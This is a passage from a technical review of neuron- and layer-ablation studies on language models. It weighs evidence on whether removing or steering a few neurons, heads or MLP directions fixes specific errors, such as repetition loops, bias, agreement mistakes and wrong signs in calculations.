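| 31B | 1,062 neurons zeroed | 36 of 60 | 14 → 1 | 13 → 3 |
| 26B | 3 experts switched off | 21 and 22 of 30 | 10 → 3 | 9 → 6 |

All of these edits are between 29% and 73% of the way through the network, so they are not evidence about the final block.

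The new runs used new random seeds, reworded versions of four of the original prompts, and two new lists, the US states and the chemical elements. Across the four models, loops fell from 46 to 12 in 384 runs. Neither the original nor the edited models looped on the new lists, so the results support the repair for new wordings of a known trigger but can't show whether it would stop loops on a new subject.

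Stopping a loop also does not guarantee a complete answer. On the new prompts with reasoning on, the original E2B model never looped and finished 44 of 48 answers. The edited model looped once and finished 33, and its lists contained about 13 fewer distinct items on average. With reasoning off, however, the same edit removed all six loops and raised the number of finished answers from 46 to 48.

The edits seem to have done little damage elsewhere, but the tests were too small to rule out a loss of several points. Lazaridis and colleagues ran the four edited models on 500 questions from each of three further benchmarks that were not used to choose the edits. None of the 12 comparisons showed a statistically detectable change. The largest drop was 3.4 points, for E2B on a yes-or-no reading test, with a 95% interval from a loss of 8.4 points to a gain of 1.6.

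When given more tokens to reason, the larger models looped less after the edit but also finished fewer answers. The tests so far stopped each answer after 1,536 tokens. Lazaridis and colleagues also ran the three most troublesome prompts with reasoning on and limits of about 4,000 or 8,000 tokens. In the 31B model, the edit cut exact loops from 24 to 10 in 48 runs. But runs in which the model kept correcting itself until it ran out of tokens rose from 6 to 26, and finished answers fell from 16 to 10. The 26B model showed the same pattern, and its finished answers fell from 14 to 9. The edited E2B and E4B models finished at least 46 of 48 answers in every long-run setting.

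In these long runs, the 31B model repeatedly returned to the same episode title of *The Wire* and output statements that it must be hallucinating. Lazaridis and colleagues think the model lacks precise enough information about the titles, which an edit that suppresses repetition cannot supply. They did not establish this, but it fits the shift from exact loops to endless self-correction. If they are right, the 1,062 neurons help determine what the model does when it lacks a fact, and removing them changes the symptom but not its cause.

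The 31B edit also seems to have removed some useful repetition. When listing constellations, the original model often ended its reasoning with an alphabetical check, noting that there were none under W, X, Y or Z. With a limit of about 4,000 tokens, it completed the list in 5 of 8 runs. The edited model completed it in only one. In the others, it left out the check and kept correcting itself without finishing.

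E4B best fits the view that a few neurons cause some specific errors. Ablating three neurons greatly reduced its errors on new runs, none of the random sets described in the previous section worked nearly as well, and the edited model's lists were about as complete as before. But this evidence covers only one model, one kind of failure and four reworded prompts. The phrase "a few neurons" is hard to justify for the 31B model.

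### Bible verses and the number 9.11

The best-known case for this view concerns a single error, the wrong comparison of 9.8 and 9.11 described earlier. It comes from work with Monitor, a neuron-browsing tool that the non-profit research group Transluce released in October 2024. Monitor shows which neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct contribute to a reply and lets the user suppress them.

Monitor relies on a plain-language description of each neuron. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) trained a second language model to write these descriptions and released them for every neuron in the model in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*. A program generated 20 candidates for each neuron and kept the one that best predicted when the neuron would activate. The descriptions let users search for a concept such as Bible verses without examining hundreds of thousands of neurons by hand.

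Transluce reported that removing the neurons tied to Bible verses raised accuracy on such comparisons by 21 percentage points. This is much better evidence than one corrected answer, because flipping one close decision by luck cannot raise accuracy that much across a whole set of questions.

The types of comparison in the test set matter, though. In 9.8 against 9.11, the number with fewer digits is larger. If most of the questions have this form, an edit that nudges the model towards the shorter number will raise accuracy without correcting any confusion about verses. Testing pairs such as 9.8 and 9.93, where the longer number is larger, would help distinguish such a nudge from a real correction. The neuron descriptions can't settle this, because they predict when a neuron activates, not which answer it favours. *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors* later repaired the same mistake through attention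 heads instead.

A reader who commented on *Introducing Transluce*, the group's launch announcement, described a similar repair. Llama had answered that "berry" contained no letter r. The tool showed groups of neurons associated with Indian cities and with currency, presumably because "Rs" is an abbreviation for rupees. After the reader suppressed them, Llama gave the correct answer of two. A single anecdote is very weak evidence, but the supposed cause is again an association from one context that interferes in another.

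A person can often find a few descriptions, among hundreds of thousands, that seem to explain an error. This is a reason for caution about both explanations, which are appealing partly because the neurons' descriptions make sense of the mistake. The descriptions also cover every layer, so neither case is evidence about the final block in particular.

### Social bias and the final layer

A study of social bias comes closer to the final block. Martra, Martínez Cámara and Ureña López (2026), in *Fairness Pruning*, started from the hypothesis that bias is concentrated in identifiable neurons and not spread over the whole network. They gave models pairs of prompts that differed in one attribute, such as "A man approached the officer on the street" and "A woman approached the officer on the street", and compared the activations. Each neuron's score was

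$$B_i = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P}\left|\bar a_i^{(1)}(p) - \bar a_i^{(2)}(p)\right|$$

where $P$ is the set of prompt pairs and the two terms are the neuron's average activations over the first and second prompts of a pair.

This score picks out neurons whose activations change with the person in the prompt. Unlike a gradient-weighted contribution, it includes neither the write vector nor the direction of the effect, so a neuron that pushes towards a stereotype and one that pushes against it can get the same high score.

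Martra and colleagues took the 200 highest-scoring neurons for each attribute and language and found them concentrated in the final layer. In Salamandra-2B, which was trained with a strong emphasis on Spanish, 79% to 94% of them were in that layer. The share was 54% to 80% in Llama-3.2-1B and 37.5% to 69% in Llama-3.2-3B.

The score compares raw activations, whose typical size can differ between layers, so high scores in the final layer don't establish that bias is located there. If final-layer neurons generally have larger activations, they will dominate the ranking for almost any change of wording. A small group of neurons ranked in the top 0.1% for all five attributes tested, and 69% to 100% of them were in the final layer, depending on the model and language, which points towards a general effect of this sort. Scoring pairs that differ in a neutral word, such as "red" and "blue", would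 be a useful check.

Martra and colleagues then zeroed between 1 and 40 of the highest-scoring neurons and tested the models on BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about stereotypes. Half of the questions are ambiguous, so the right answer is that there isn't enough information. The other half supply the missing fact. A positive bias score means that the model's answers lean towards the stereotype, and a negative score means that they lean the other way. These are the scores for questions about religion:

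| Model | Neurons zeroed | Bias score, ambiguous questions | Bias score, questions with the missing fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0 | 5.33% | 3.74% |
| | 1 | 5.00% | 4.76% |
| | 5 | 3.67% | 4.63% |
| | 40 | 6.67% | 6.62% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0 | 6.00% | 3.84% |
| | 5 | 6.67% | 4.00% |
| | 20 | 1.50% | −1.67% |

A bias score measures how much more often a model's wrong answers follow a stereotype than go against one, so it can be low even when most answers are wrong. Before any ablation, Llama-3.2-1B answered only 10% of all the ambiguous questions correctly, yet its overall bias score on them was 1.7%. On 1,000 such questions, this would mean about 900 wrong answers, with only about 17 more following a stereotype than going against one. An ablation could therefore bring the score to zero by making the model err equally in both directions, without increasing the number of correct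 answers.

The results in the table are inconsistent. Zeroing five neurons in the 1B model lowered one score and raised the other, and zeroing 40 raised both. In the 3B model, zeroing 20 neurons even turned the second score negative. Martra and colleagues explain the mixed results by saying that their ranking ignored sign, so it put neurons with opposite effects into one set. This is reasonable, though some of the changes are also small enough to be noise. The ambiguous scores for religion are all multiples of 1/600, which suggests that they come from 600 questions. If so, five answers switching from the stereotyped option to the opposite one would produce the whole drop from 5.33% to 3.67%.

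None of these experiments removed random sets of neurons of the same size for comparison, but an accidental control in Salamandra-2B showed that, at least in that model, the effects were not specific to the attribute used to choose the neurons. When Martra and colleagues zeroed neurons selected for age, the model's score on ambiguous Spanish questions about religion also changed, from −9.72% to −14.81% with five neurons and to −7.87% with twenty.

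Some individual replies also improved after ablation, while others got worse. When the 1B model completed a sentence about a police officer approaching a Black man, it had the officer threaten to shoot him. With five neurons zeroed, it had the officer threaten to search him instead. The same ablation made the model add racial hostility to a story about a Latino family, though its original version of the story had none.

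In the experiment most relevant to the final block, Martra and colleagues zeroed neuron 166 in the last layer of Llama-3.2-1B. This neuron had the highest score for religion, 32% above the next one. Zeroing it hardly changed the model's overall bias scores, and the model produced the same text as before on five of nine test prompts. They conclude that the rest of the circuit compensates for the loss.

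That explanation does not work well for a neuron in the last block, because no other neuron can compensate for its removal within a single prediction. More likely, the neuron's activation varies a lot with the religion in the prompt, but its write vector shifts the logits of the competing answers by about the same amount. A gradient-weighted score would have ranked such a neuron low.

The ablations did little harm to general ability. Across four ablations of 5 to 20 neurons, Llama-3.2-1B kept an average of 99.5% of its original scores on five benchmarks. This is consistent with the view that a few neurons cause some specific errors, but ablating neurons that have little effect on anything would give the same result.

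Choosing neurons by the direction of their effect seems to give cleaner results. Martra and colleagues describe earlier work on BERT, an older transformer that fills in missing words. In that work, Voria and colleagues used integrated gradients to find neurons that pushed the model towards a particular stereotyped completion. They found one to three neurons for each stereotyped association, and zeroing them consistently lowered the model's confidence in that completion. This fits the small-cause view better, although lower confidence need not change the model's answer.

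### About a hundred neurons for subject-verb agreement

There is also evidence that a small set of neurons can control correct behaviour. Arora and colleagues tested whether Llama 3.1 8B preferred "have" or "has" after beginnings such as "The secretaries near the cars". They used four sentence patterns, with 300 pairs of sentences to select the neurons and 40 other pairs to test them. The two sentences in each pair differed only in whether the subject was singular or plural.

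Besides the test described in the previous section, which keeps the chosen neurons and averages the rest, they did the reverse, averaging the chosen set and leaving the others alone, to see whether the preference disappeared. About 100 neurons were enough to control the choice of verb, and about 200 gave almost perfect results on both tests. The model has around 459,000 MLP neurons. (The count treats one neuron at two token positions as two units, so the number of different neurons may be even smaller.)

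For this grammatical choice, at least, Arora and colleagues found that neurons gave explanations as compact as those from sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to break activations into simpler features. This answers one objection to small repairs, since many researchers had assumed that single neurons were the wrong units for explaining a model because each concept is spread over many of them.

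The model's agreement errors could arise in several ways, so it doesn't follow that a hundred neurons cause them. Suppose the model writes "The keys to the cabinet is". Neurons that respond to "cabinet" may outweigh those that respond to "keys", in which case removing the first group could help. Or the neurons for "keys" may be too weak and need amplifying, and there may be nothing harmful to remove. A third possibility is that the same neurons process the grammatical number of whichever noun attention passes to them, so removing them would correct this sentence but break many others.

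In another experiment in the same paper, Arora and colleagues gave the instruction-tuned version of the model 50 questions like "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" and scaled the activation of a neuron in layer 23 between zero and twice its normal value. In a majority of cases, they could change the model's top answer from the capital to the state, for example from Austin to Texas. This shows that changing one neuron's activation can make a correct answer wrong, but not that the model's natural mistakes on such questions come from a neuron that someone could usefully remove.

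For the Dallas question they also traced 257 important neurons, picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions, and sorted these into six groups. Changing the activations of any one group, except the "state" group, changed the model's top answer. One group of three neurons promotes "Austin", and two of the three are in the final block. The final block therefore contains neurons that favour a particular answer. Promoting "Austin" is correct for the Dallas question, but it would favour a wrong answer if someone asked for the largest city in Texas, which is Houston.

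## The view that some neurons hurt accuracy on a particular dataset

Some researchers think that a neuron can help on one dataset and hurt on another, as the "Austin" neurons would on different questions about Texas. They suggest that a neuron may respond to a shortcut, a cue that often accompanies the right answer without being the reason for it. For example, a neuron might respond to the word "not" in a film review by raising the logit of "negative". This helps with "not worth seeing" but hurts with "not a dull moment". The neuron would lower accuracy on a dataset with many reviews like the second and raise it on others, so which neurons are worth removing depends on the dataset.

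This claim concerns accuracy over hundreds or thousands of questions, which need not all involve the same mistake. If the claim is right, ablating neurons chosen on one dataset should help less on other datasets, or even lower accuracy there.

The idea predates current language models. *Neuron Shapley* (2020) scores neurons with a method from game theory. It distinguishes neurons critical to one class from those critical to the whole network, and proposes repairing models by removing a few neurons. *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026) reports that ablating 26 neurons shared by "classical" and "jazz" in an audio model improved its recognition of "country" and "pop".

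### Why a well-trained model might contain harmful parts

A trained model can have parts that make it worse at something, even though training adjusts every weight to reduce errors. Nguyen, Bair and Kolter (2026), in *Can Capability Enhancement be Localized?*, show mathematically how this can happen. They studied attention heads, which carry information between tokens, rather than MLP neurons.

Their toy model has three heads and learns two tasks that share an input, which is either +1 or −1. In task A the right answer doesn't depend on this input, so its ideal weight is 0. In task B the answer does depend on it, and the ideal weight is, say, 2. The model must use the same weight for both tasks, so the best compromise is 1, which leaves a squared error of 1 on each task.

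Nguyen and colleagues prove that training from small random weights puts almost all of the shared number's weight into one head. Each task also has its own useful input, which has a 2/3 chance of ending up in a different head. The head with the shared number therefore has a 4/9 chance of carrying nothing else useful. In that case, removing it cuts the error on task A from 1 to 0 but raises the error on task B from 1 to 4.

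The toy model had already reached the best possible average over the two tasks, but removing a part still improved one of them. So a gain on one dataset doesn't mean training went wrong, and it may come with a larger loss elsewhere.

Nguyen and colleagues also tested three real models with about 3 billion parameters each. They removed each head one at a time, shortlisted the ten whose removal helped most, tried removing every combination of up to three of those, and tested the best combination on new questions. Accuracy rose for all 12 model-task pairs, by 1.3 to 13.1 percentage points. The largest gain was on arithmetic, where SmolLM3 went from 70.4% to 83.5%. They chose the heads using up to 2,000 examples per task, so luck in the selection is a smaller worry than in many neuron studies. But they report gains only on the task used to choose the heads, so we can't tell whether other tasks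 suffered as they do in the toy model.

### Global and per-dataset selection

Researchers can look for harmful neurons in two ways. In global selection, they remove the same neurons for every input. In per-dataset selection, they use examples from each dataset to choose a separate set for it.

Suppose a neuron's average contribution to the margin is −0.9 on dataset A and +0.5 on datasets B and C. Per-dataset selection removes the neuron for A, which should raise the average margin there by about 0.9, and keeps it for B and C. Global selection keeps it everywhere, because its average over the three datasets is about +0.03.

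The global result depends on the mix of questions. If A has 500 questions while B and C have 100 each, and the researcher averages over questions instead of datasets, the neuron's average becomes −0.5. Global selection would then remove the neuron, reducing accuracy on both B and C.

If ablating a single global set of neurons raises accuracy on several datasets, including one that wasn't used to choose the set, that is good evidence that the neurons are harmful in general. Choosing neurons separately for each dataset can produce larger gains, because the choice doesn't have to preserve accuracy on the other datasets. However, a gain on one dataset shows only that the ablation helps on that dataset. Using such a repair also requires knowing which dataset a new question resembles, and real users' questions aren't labeled with that information.

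A per-dataset gain may also have nothing to do with shortcuts. Imagine a final-block neuron with a constant activation that always lowers "yes" relative to "no" by 0.4 logits. If "yes" is the right answer to 70% of the questions in a dataset, the neuron's average contribution to the margin is

$$0.7 \times (-0.4) + 0.3 \times (+0.4) = -0.16$$

so a ranking will list it as harmful. In a dataset where only 30% of the answers are "yes", the average is +0.16 and the neuron looks helpful. This is exactly the pattern that the shortcut view predicts, yet it comes entirely from the balance of labels. Zeroing the neuron would simply add the kind of constant offset described earlier, here 0.4 logits towards "yes".

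Researchers can check for this by testing on equal numbers of each answer, or by comparing the ablation with the best constant shift. Mean ablation, which leaves a constant activation unchanged, is another useful check.

A dataset's format can mislead in a similar way. If a test accepts only a single letter as an answer and a model tends to begin with "The answer is", an ablation that makes the model give the letter immediately will raise its score without improving its knowledge.

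A method designed to find neurons specific to one kind of data may pick out neurons that the model also uses on other data. *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025) identifies neurons that respond to misspelt text. Ablating them lowered accuracy on clean text as well in every model tested.

The effect of switching off neurons also depends heavily on how they are chosen. *Target-Oriented Pretraining Data Selection via Neuron-Activated Graph* (2026) reports that switching off the 28 neurons with the highest average impact barely affected a model, while switching off the 28 whose impact differed most between a sentence-completion test and random text cut performance by 17.8%. The experiment measured damage, not repair, but it suggests that ranking neurons by average impact can miss the ones that matter most for a particular dataset.

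### Removing part of one layer for each dataset

The most direct evidence that removing neurons can raise accuracy on a dataset comes from Ali and colleagues, who worked with multiple-choice tests. They suspected that models rely on dataset-specific shortcuts, and that the neurons behind these shortcuts are among those that most influence the model's answers.

For each dataset, they took about ten random training examples and scored every MLP neuron with integrated gradients. The quantity they differentiated was the model's highest logit, whether or not that answer was right. They then removed the highest-scoring 5% to 40% of neurons, in steps of 5%, from one layer at a time, and kept the layer and percentage that gave the best accuracy on the same examples. (They zeroed each neuron's gate, which makes its whole activation zero.)

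Scoring the neurons doesn't require correct answers, but choosing a layer and percentage by accuracy does. With 32 layers and eight percentages, there are 256 options, but accuracy on ten examples can take only 11 values, so many options must tie. Some will also do well by luck.

Even so, the chosen options worked on the separate test questions. These are the accuracies for Llama2-7B-chat:

| Dataset | Original model | Random neurons removed | Selected neurons removed |
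|---|---|---|---|
| XNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 63.11% | 63.22% | 63.78% |
| MMLU (school and university subjects) | 44.90% | 44.10% | 49.68% |
| SST2 (positive or negative film reviews) | 88.63% | 88.65% | 93.54% |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) | 70.52% | 70.51% | 78.12% |
| Balanced COPA (causes and effects) | 70.80% | 66.00% | 74.40% |

The MMLU test has about 14,000 questions, so a gain of 4.78 points means roughly 670 more correct answers, far too many to be due to chance. Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B improved on all six datasets tested, by between 0.6 and 10.3 points. The table shows a much smaller gain on XNLI. Ordinary fine-tuning on the full training data raises Llama2-7B-chat's XNLI accuracy to 90.07%, so the ablation left nearly all of the errors that better training could correct.

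For SST2 on Llama2-7B-chat, the best layer was layer 10 of 32, not the final block. In Llama-3.1-8B, the best results came from removing thousands of neurons rather than a few: about 3,600 of the 14,336 in a layer (25%) for SST2, and about 5,000 (35%) for BoolQ.

The random control is less convincing than it looks. On the three newer models, removing random neurons left accuracy unchanged to two decimal places in 12 of 18 comparisons. Removing thousands of neurons from a layer would normally change at least a few answers among several thousand questions, and the gains and losses would rarely cancel so closely. The random sets may have been much smaller than the selected ones, or in layers where removal has little effect. A stronger control would put random sets of the same size through the same search over layers and percentages.

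Another result fits poorly with the idea that the removed neurons were responsible for errors. Ali and colleagues repeated the selection on Llama-3.1-8B using only examples that the model had answered correctly, and then using only examples it had got wrong:

| Examples used for selection | BoolQ accuracy | SST2 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 75.19% | 88.87% |
| Random examples | 82.35% | 92.14% |
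| Only correct answers | 85.25% | 92.14% |
| Only wrong answers | 79.81% | 87.50% |

Selecting neurons from the model's errors worked worst, and on SST2 the edited model did worse than the original. If the method worked by finding neurons that push towards wrong answers, errors should have been the best place to look. Ali and colleagues suggest that errors have many causes besides shortcuts, whereas confident correct answers reveal the shortcuts clearly. This is possible, but when the model answers correctly, the highest logit belongs to the right answer, so neurons that support right answers score highly. Neurons that raise all the answers together also score highly, because the score measures one logit and not a margin. Removing these neurons could help by changing the model's general preference for one label, as in the yes-or-no example. Accuracy broken down by label would help to distinguish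 these explanations.

The repair doesn't depend much on which ten examples the researchers draw. Five random draws for BoolQ gave an average accuracy of 82.93% with a standard deviation of 0.65 points. The draws might still have selected quite different neurons, since different sets can produce similar accuracy.

Ali and colleagues tested each set of neurons on the dataset they had used to choose it. They also ran a version of COPA in eight languages, but selected neurons separately for each language. Their results therefore do not show whether the neurons removed for BoolQ would harm SST2 or help it just as much. The claim that these neurons are specific to one dataset remains untested.

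### Amplifying neurons for each subject or question

Pan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Query-Adaptive Neuron Steering for LLMs*, adjusted neurons separately for each of the 14 subjects in MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. They amplified neurons instead of ablating them, so their work bears on whether the best set of neurons to adjust varies between subjects, but not on whether ablation repairs errors.

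A preliminary study of Qwen2.5-3B ranked the neurons in each layer by their average activation on each subject's training questions. It then multiplied the activations of the top 100 by 1.5 and those of the next 400 by 1.2. Like the bias score in the previous section, this ranking does not measure each neuron's effect on the answer.

Pan and colleagues tried editing each of the model's 36 layers separately and measured accuracy on validation questions. Editing layer 18 helped most, raising accuracy by 1.17 points. Accuracy rose for 21 of the layers, not many more than the 18 or so expected by chance. Editing those 21 layers together raised accuracy on the test questions from 31.56% to 32.92%, while editing all 36 lowered it to 29.41%. This 3.5-point gap suggests that the validation results gave some information about which layers to edit.

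The gain over the original model is less certain. MMLU-Pro has about 12,000 questions, and a fifth of them were used for testing, so the 1.36-point gain is about 33 questions. By McNemar's test, that gain is significant at the 5% level only if the edit changed the outcome on fewer than about 280 questions, and an edit to more than 10,000 neurons could easily change the outcome on more.

Results varied by subject, even though each subject had its own set of ablated neurons. Chemistry gained 5.29 points and engineering 5.13, while philosophy lost 4.95. Philosophy's drop from 33.66% to 28.71% matches a change from 34 to 29 correct answers out of 101, so the loss may be only five questions. Differences this small are weak evidence of which subjects an edit helps.

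Pan and colleagues then trained a small extra network, called a gate, to choose a multiplier for every neuron on each question. On the larger Qwen3-8B, this raised average accuracy by 4.33 points and improved 13 of the 14 subjects, whereas the fixed edits for each subject raised it by only 0.45 points. This fits the view that the right adjustment depends on the input. However, the multipliers lie between 1 and 1.7, so the gate can't weaken a neuron. The gate also has about 50 million trained weights, so part of the gain may come from what it learned, and it doesn't give a short list of harmful neurons that a person could read.

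### "Good" and "bad" neurons

Li, Pang and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing whether removal should differ between tasks in *Identifying Good and Bad Neurons for Task-Level Controllable LLMs*. Their method, NeuronLLM, looks for "good" neurons that support the right answer and "bad" neurons that work against it. They tested it on four tasks: identifying names, dividing sentences into phrases, judging sentiment and commonsense reasoning.

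Li and colleagues made three versions of each four-option question, with the options in different orders, which made them less likely to select a neuron just because it favours the letter B. They scored neurons by integrated gradients, using the probability of the correct option relative to the other three, which falls when a wrong option becomes more likely. They used only five questions per task to select neurons. They excluded any neuron that seemed strongly good on one of the five and strongly bad on another, then took the 100 best and 100 worst of the rest as the two groups. These neurons came from across the network, mostly from the middle and top layers.

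The gains are relative, so a rise in accuracy from 50% to 55% counts as 10%. Silencing bad neurons without amplifying any raised the accuracy of LLaMA 2-7B by 24.3% on sentiment, 10.0% on names and 8.9% on commonsense, or about 14, 6 and 5 percentage points. It did not help with dividing sentences into phrases. The average gain was 19.3% in Baichuan 2-7B but 3.7% in LLaMA 2-13B. Silencing random neurons had almost no effect.

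The large sentiment gain may be partly due to the answer format. The dataset has three labels, positive, neutral and negative, so Li and colleagues added "Not Sure" as a fourth option, which is never correct. Silencing neurons that favour this option would raise accuracy without improving the model's judgement of sentiment. Also, half of the test questions were chosen because LLaMA 2-7B could handle them and half because it could not. An ordinary test might contain fewer errors to fix, and more correct answers that silencing neurons could turn into errors.

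Li and colleagues got larger average gains by both silencing bad neurons and doubling good ones than by doing either alone. They conclude that the two groups work together. But they tried a range of proportions, from all good to all bad, and reported the best. Because that range included each group alone, the combined result could hardly be worse than either.

In another experiment on LLaMA 2-7B, they took neurons specific to sentiment or to commonsense, doubled the good ones and silenced the bad ones, and measured the effect on both tasks:

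| Neurons adjusted | Relative change in sentiment accuracy | Relative change in commonsense accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment: 720 good, 480 bad | +10.7% | −11.8% |
| Commonsense: 100 good, 400 bad | −18.3% | +10.7% |

Each edit helped its own task and hurt the other, as we would expect on the per-dataset view. But this is weak evidence about removing neurons, because doubling hundreds of good neurons might have caused all the damage to the other task, and silencing the bad ones none. Li and colleagues also left out neurons that the tasks shared, which makes conflict between the edits more likely.

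They did test those common neurons separately, and this gives a rough comparison of global and per-dataset selection. A neuron counted as common if it was on the good lists, or the bad lists, of more than one task. Adjusting 100 common neurons improved all four tasks in all three models. These are the average relative gains in accuracy:

| Model | Separate set for each task | Common neurons |
|---|---|---|
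| LLaMA 2-7B | 16.7% | 11.2% |
| Baichuan 2-7B | 22.8% | 18.9% |
| LLaMA 2-13B | 9.2% | 5.4% |

The common neurons gave between 59% and 83% of the gain from separate sets for each dataset. On commonsense questions, Baichuan 2-7B did better with the common neurons (12.4%) than with the set chosen for that task (10.0%), which suggests that five questions are too few to find the best neurons for a task. Much of the benefit of per-dataset selection may come from neurons that matter for several tasks. However, the comparison includes doubling neurons as well as silencing them. All four tasks also used the same multiple-choice format, so the common neurons might affect how the model handles answer options rather than an ability the tasks share.

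None of these studies compares global and per-dataset ablation in the final block, but two observations suggest that the difference may be smaller there than in the middle of the network. Li and colleagues found that many of the common neurons were in deeper layers. Pan and colleagues found that the most active neurons differed most between subjects in layer 25 of 36 and overlapped more again in layer 35. Both observations are inconclusive because a neuron can be active on two datasets but improve accuracy on one and reduce it on the other.

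Researchers could test this view fairly simply by choosing ten final-block neurons on each of three datasets and another ten on all three combined, using the same total number of examples for each set. They could then ablate each set and measure accuracy on all three datasets and on a fourth not used for selection. If ablating the neurons chosen on one dataset helped mainly on that dataset, with labels balanced and the answer format varied, that would support the per-dataset view. For one-token answers in a Llama-style model, one forward pass per question would be enough to compare all four sets.

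## The view that errors are spread over many shared units

Looking for neurons to remove makes sense only if removing some of them would improve the model, at least for one error or one dataset. Some researchers doubt that such neurons exist. They think the same parts of the model produce both right and wrong answers, and that errors occur when the contributions of those parts happen to add up to a wrong answer on a particular input.

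One argument for this view is that training keeps whatever lowers the average error over an enormous amount of text, so a neuron that only caused mistakes should not last long. Even in the toy model of Nguyen and colleagues, removing one head perfected one task, but that head was essential to the other.

Removing a few neurons also can't fix an error that many neurons each contribute to slightly. Suppose a model gets a question wrong with a margin of −5 logits, and a thousand neurons each push towards the wrong answer by at most 0.03 logits. Removing the twenty strongest raises the margin by at most 0.6, so the answer stays wrong. Correcting it would require removing at least 167 neurons, most of which probably help on other questions.

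### Wrong signs in long calculations

*Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* provides the most detailed evidence. It examines a mistake at a single token, where a model working through a long calculation writes a minus instead of a plus, or the reverse, but does the rest of the arithmetic correctly. In one case, Qwen-2.5-72B answered 323 instead of 83 because of one wrong minus.

The researchers gave five open models two kinds of problem: determinants of 4×4 matrices, which require adding and subtracting many products, and integration by parts, a calculus rule that contains a minus sign. They collected 1,528 sign errors and 1,725 correct solutions. They used one batch to choose which layers to edit, wrote down most of their predictions, and then tested the predictions on a second batch. Of 29 predictions, 23 held.

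For each solution, they fed the model its own text up to the token before the sign and measured the written sign's lead, which is its logit minus the other sign's. When the written sign is wrong, the lead is the negative of the margin.

They also calculated what the lead would be if the model had to answer after each layer. Among errors with a clear final lead, between 70% and 100% had their largest lead in the last quarter of the network, depending on the model and task. Correct signs followed the same pattern, except on Gemma's determinants. The same few late MLPs usually added to the lead whether the sign was right or wrong.

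Next, the researchers removed parts of each model. They zeroed attention heads one at a time. For an MLP, they removed only the part of its output that favours one sign over the other:

$$h \leftarrow h - \alpha\,(h \cdot \hat d)\,\hat d$$

Here $h$ is the MLP's output and $\hat d$ is a unit vector pointing from "plus" towards "minus", calculated from the two tokens' output vectors. With $\alpha = 1$, the MLP no longer directly favours either sign. This edit changes the combined output of thousands of neurons rather than ablating individual ones.

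Single heads did very little. In the tests on new errors, no head lowered the wrong sign's lead by more than 0.45 logits on average, and none changed which sign the model preferred. The table shows the results for MLPs on new errors:

| Model and task | Change in lead, strongest single layer | Change in lead, five late layers together | Change in lead, average of 40 random sets of five layers |
|---|---|---|---|
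| Llama-3.3-70B, determinants | −1.79 | −4.25 | −0.67 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, integrals | −3.46 | −7.09 | −0.29 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B, determinants | −0.46 | −2.52 | −0.42 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B, integrals | −0.46 | −0.98 | −0.11 |
| Gemma-3-27B, determinants | −0.52 | −1.24 | +0.49 |
| Gemma-3-27B, integrals | −0.63 | −0.91 | +0.03 |
| Mistral-Small-24B, determinants | −0.15 | −0.32 | −0.23 |
| Mistral-Small-24B, integrals | −0.18 | −0.34 | −0.07 |
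| Phi-4-14B, determinants | −0.21 | −0.19 | −2.70 |
| Phi-4-14B, integrals | −0.24 | −0.04 | −0.10 |

In Llama, Qwen and Gemma, editing the five late layers together lowered the lead by 0.9 to 7.1 logits, more than any of the 40 random sets did. The result for Qwen's integrals comes from only 26 errors. A single layer had a large effect only in Llama, where the final block accounts for nearly half of the joint effect.

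Layers can have a large joint effect without compensating for one another. On determinants, Gemma's two strongest layers lowered the lead by 0.52 and 0.38 logits, so the separate effects of five layers could add up to at most 2.04. Their joint effect was 1.24, which addition alone could explain. Qwen gives better evidence of self-repair. Its two strongest layers lowered the lead by 0.46 and 0.42, so the separate effects of all five could add up to at most 2.14, yet together they lowered it by 2.52.

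Even the large reductions in the lead seldom corrected the sign. In Llama, the joint edit reversed the preferred sign on 41 of 192 determinant errors, compared with an average of 11.5 for the random sets. On integrals, it cut the average lead from 14.6 to 7.5 logits but reversed only one sign out of 21.

The joint edit also damaged correct answers. On determinants, it reversed 15 of 138 correct signs in Gemma, compared with 7.0 for random sets, and 16 of 122 in Mistral, compared with 2.7. In Mistral, the edit lowered the lead of correct signs by 3.02 logits and that of wrong signs by 0.32, so the late layers seem to matter more for correct signs than for wrong ones.

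### An edit that removes right minuses too

In a stronger test, the researchers edited two late MLPs in each model with $\alpha = 3$, which makes them push away from the sign they previously favoured. They aimed mainly at wrong minuses, which were about twice as common as wrong pluses. These are the results for determinants, with both batches combined where the researchers had run both:

| Model | Wrong minuses reversed | Right minuses reversed | Right pluses reversed |
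|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 39% | 59% | 10% |
| Mistral | 34% | 63% | 79% |
| Llama | 35% | 95% | 0% |
| Qwen | 28% | 42% | 0% |
| Phi | 3% | 1% | 4% |

A random direction of the same size reversed only 1 of 923 wrong minuses across both tasks, so the effect is specific to the direction. But every model except Phi lost a larger share of its correct minuses than of its wrong ones. The direction encodes that the answer is a minus, but not whether that minus is correct. This strongly supports the view that errors use shared machinery.

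On integrals, the same edit gave a more encouraging result for repair, reversing 13 of Qwen's 35 wrong minuses and none of its 50 right ones. The edit also reduced the lead of the right minuses, by about 2.6 logits even at $\alpha = 1$, but their lead was larger to begin with, so none reversed. Weakening a shared component can therefore still be worthwhile if the model is much more confident when it is right.

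### Why Phi resisted

"Localization does not imply steerability" means that knowing which layers write an answer does not tell a researcher whether editing those layers will change it. Phi is the main example. Nearly all of its clear errors had their largest lead in the last quarter of the network (97% on determinants and 100% on integrals), a higher share than in any other model. Yet the strong edit reversed only 6 of 173 wrong minuses on determinants and 4 of 108 on integrals.

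The researchers give two reasons for Phi's resistance to the edit. About 15 of Phi's late layers contribute to writing the sign, and its leads are very large, with a median of 17.8 logits on determinant errors. Much of the resistance seems to come from the size of the leads, because Phi's layers did respond to the edit. The strong edit lowered Phi's lead on wrong minuses by 8.8 logits on average, nearly twice the 4.5 logits in Llama, where it reversed 35% of the wrong minuses.

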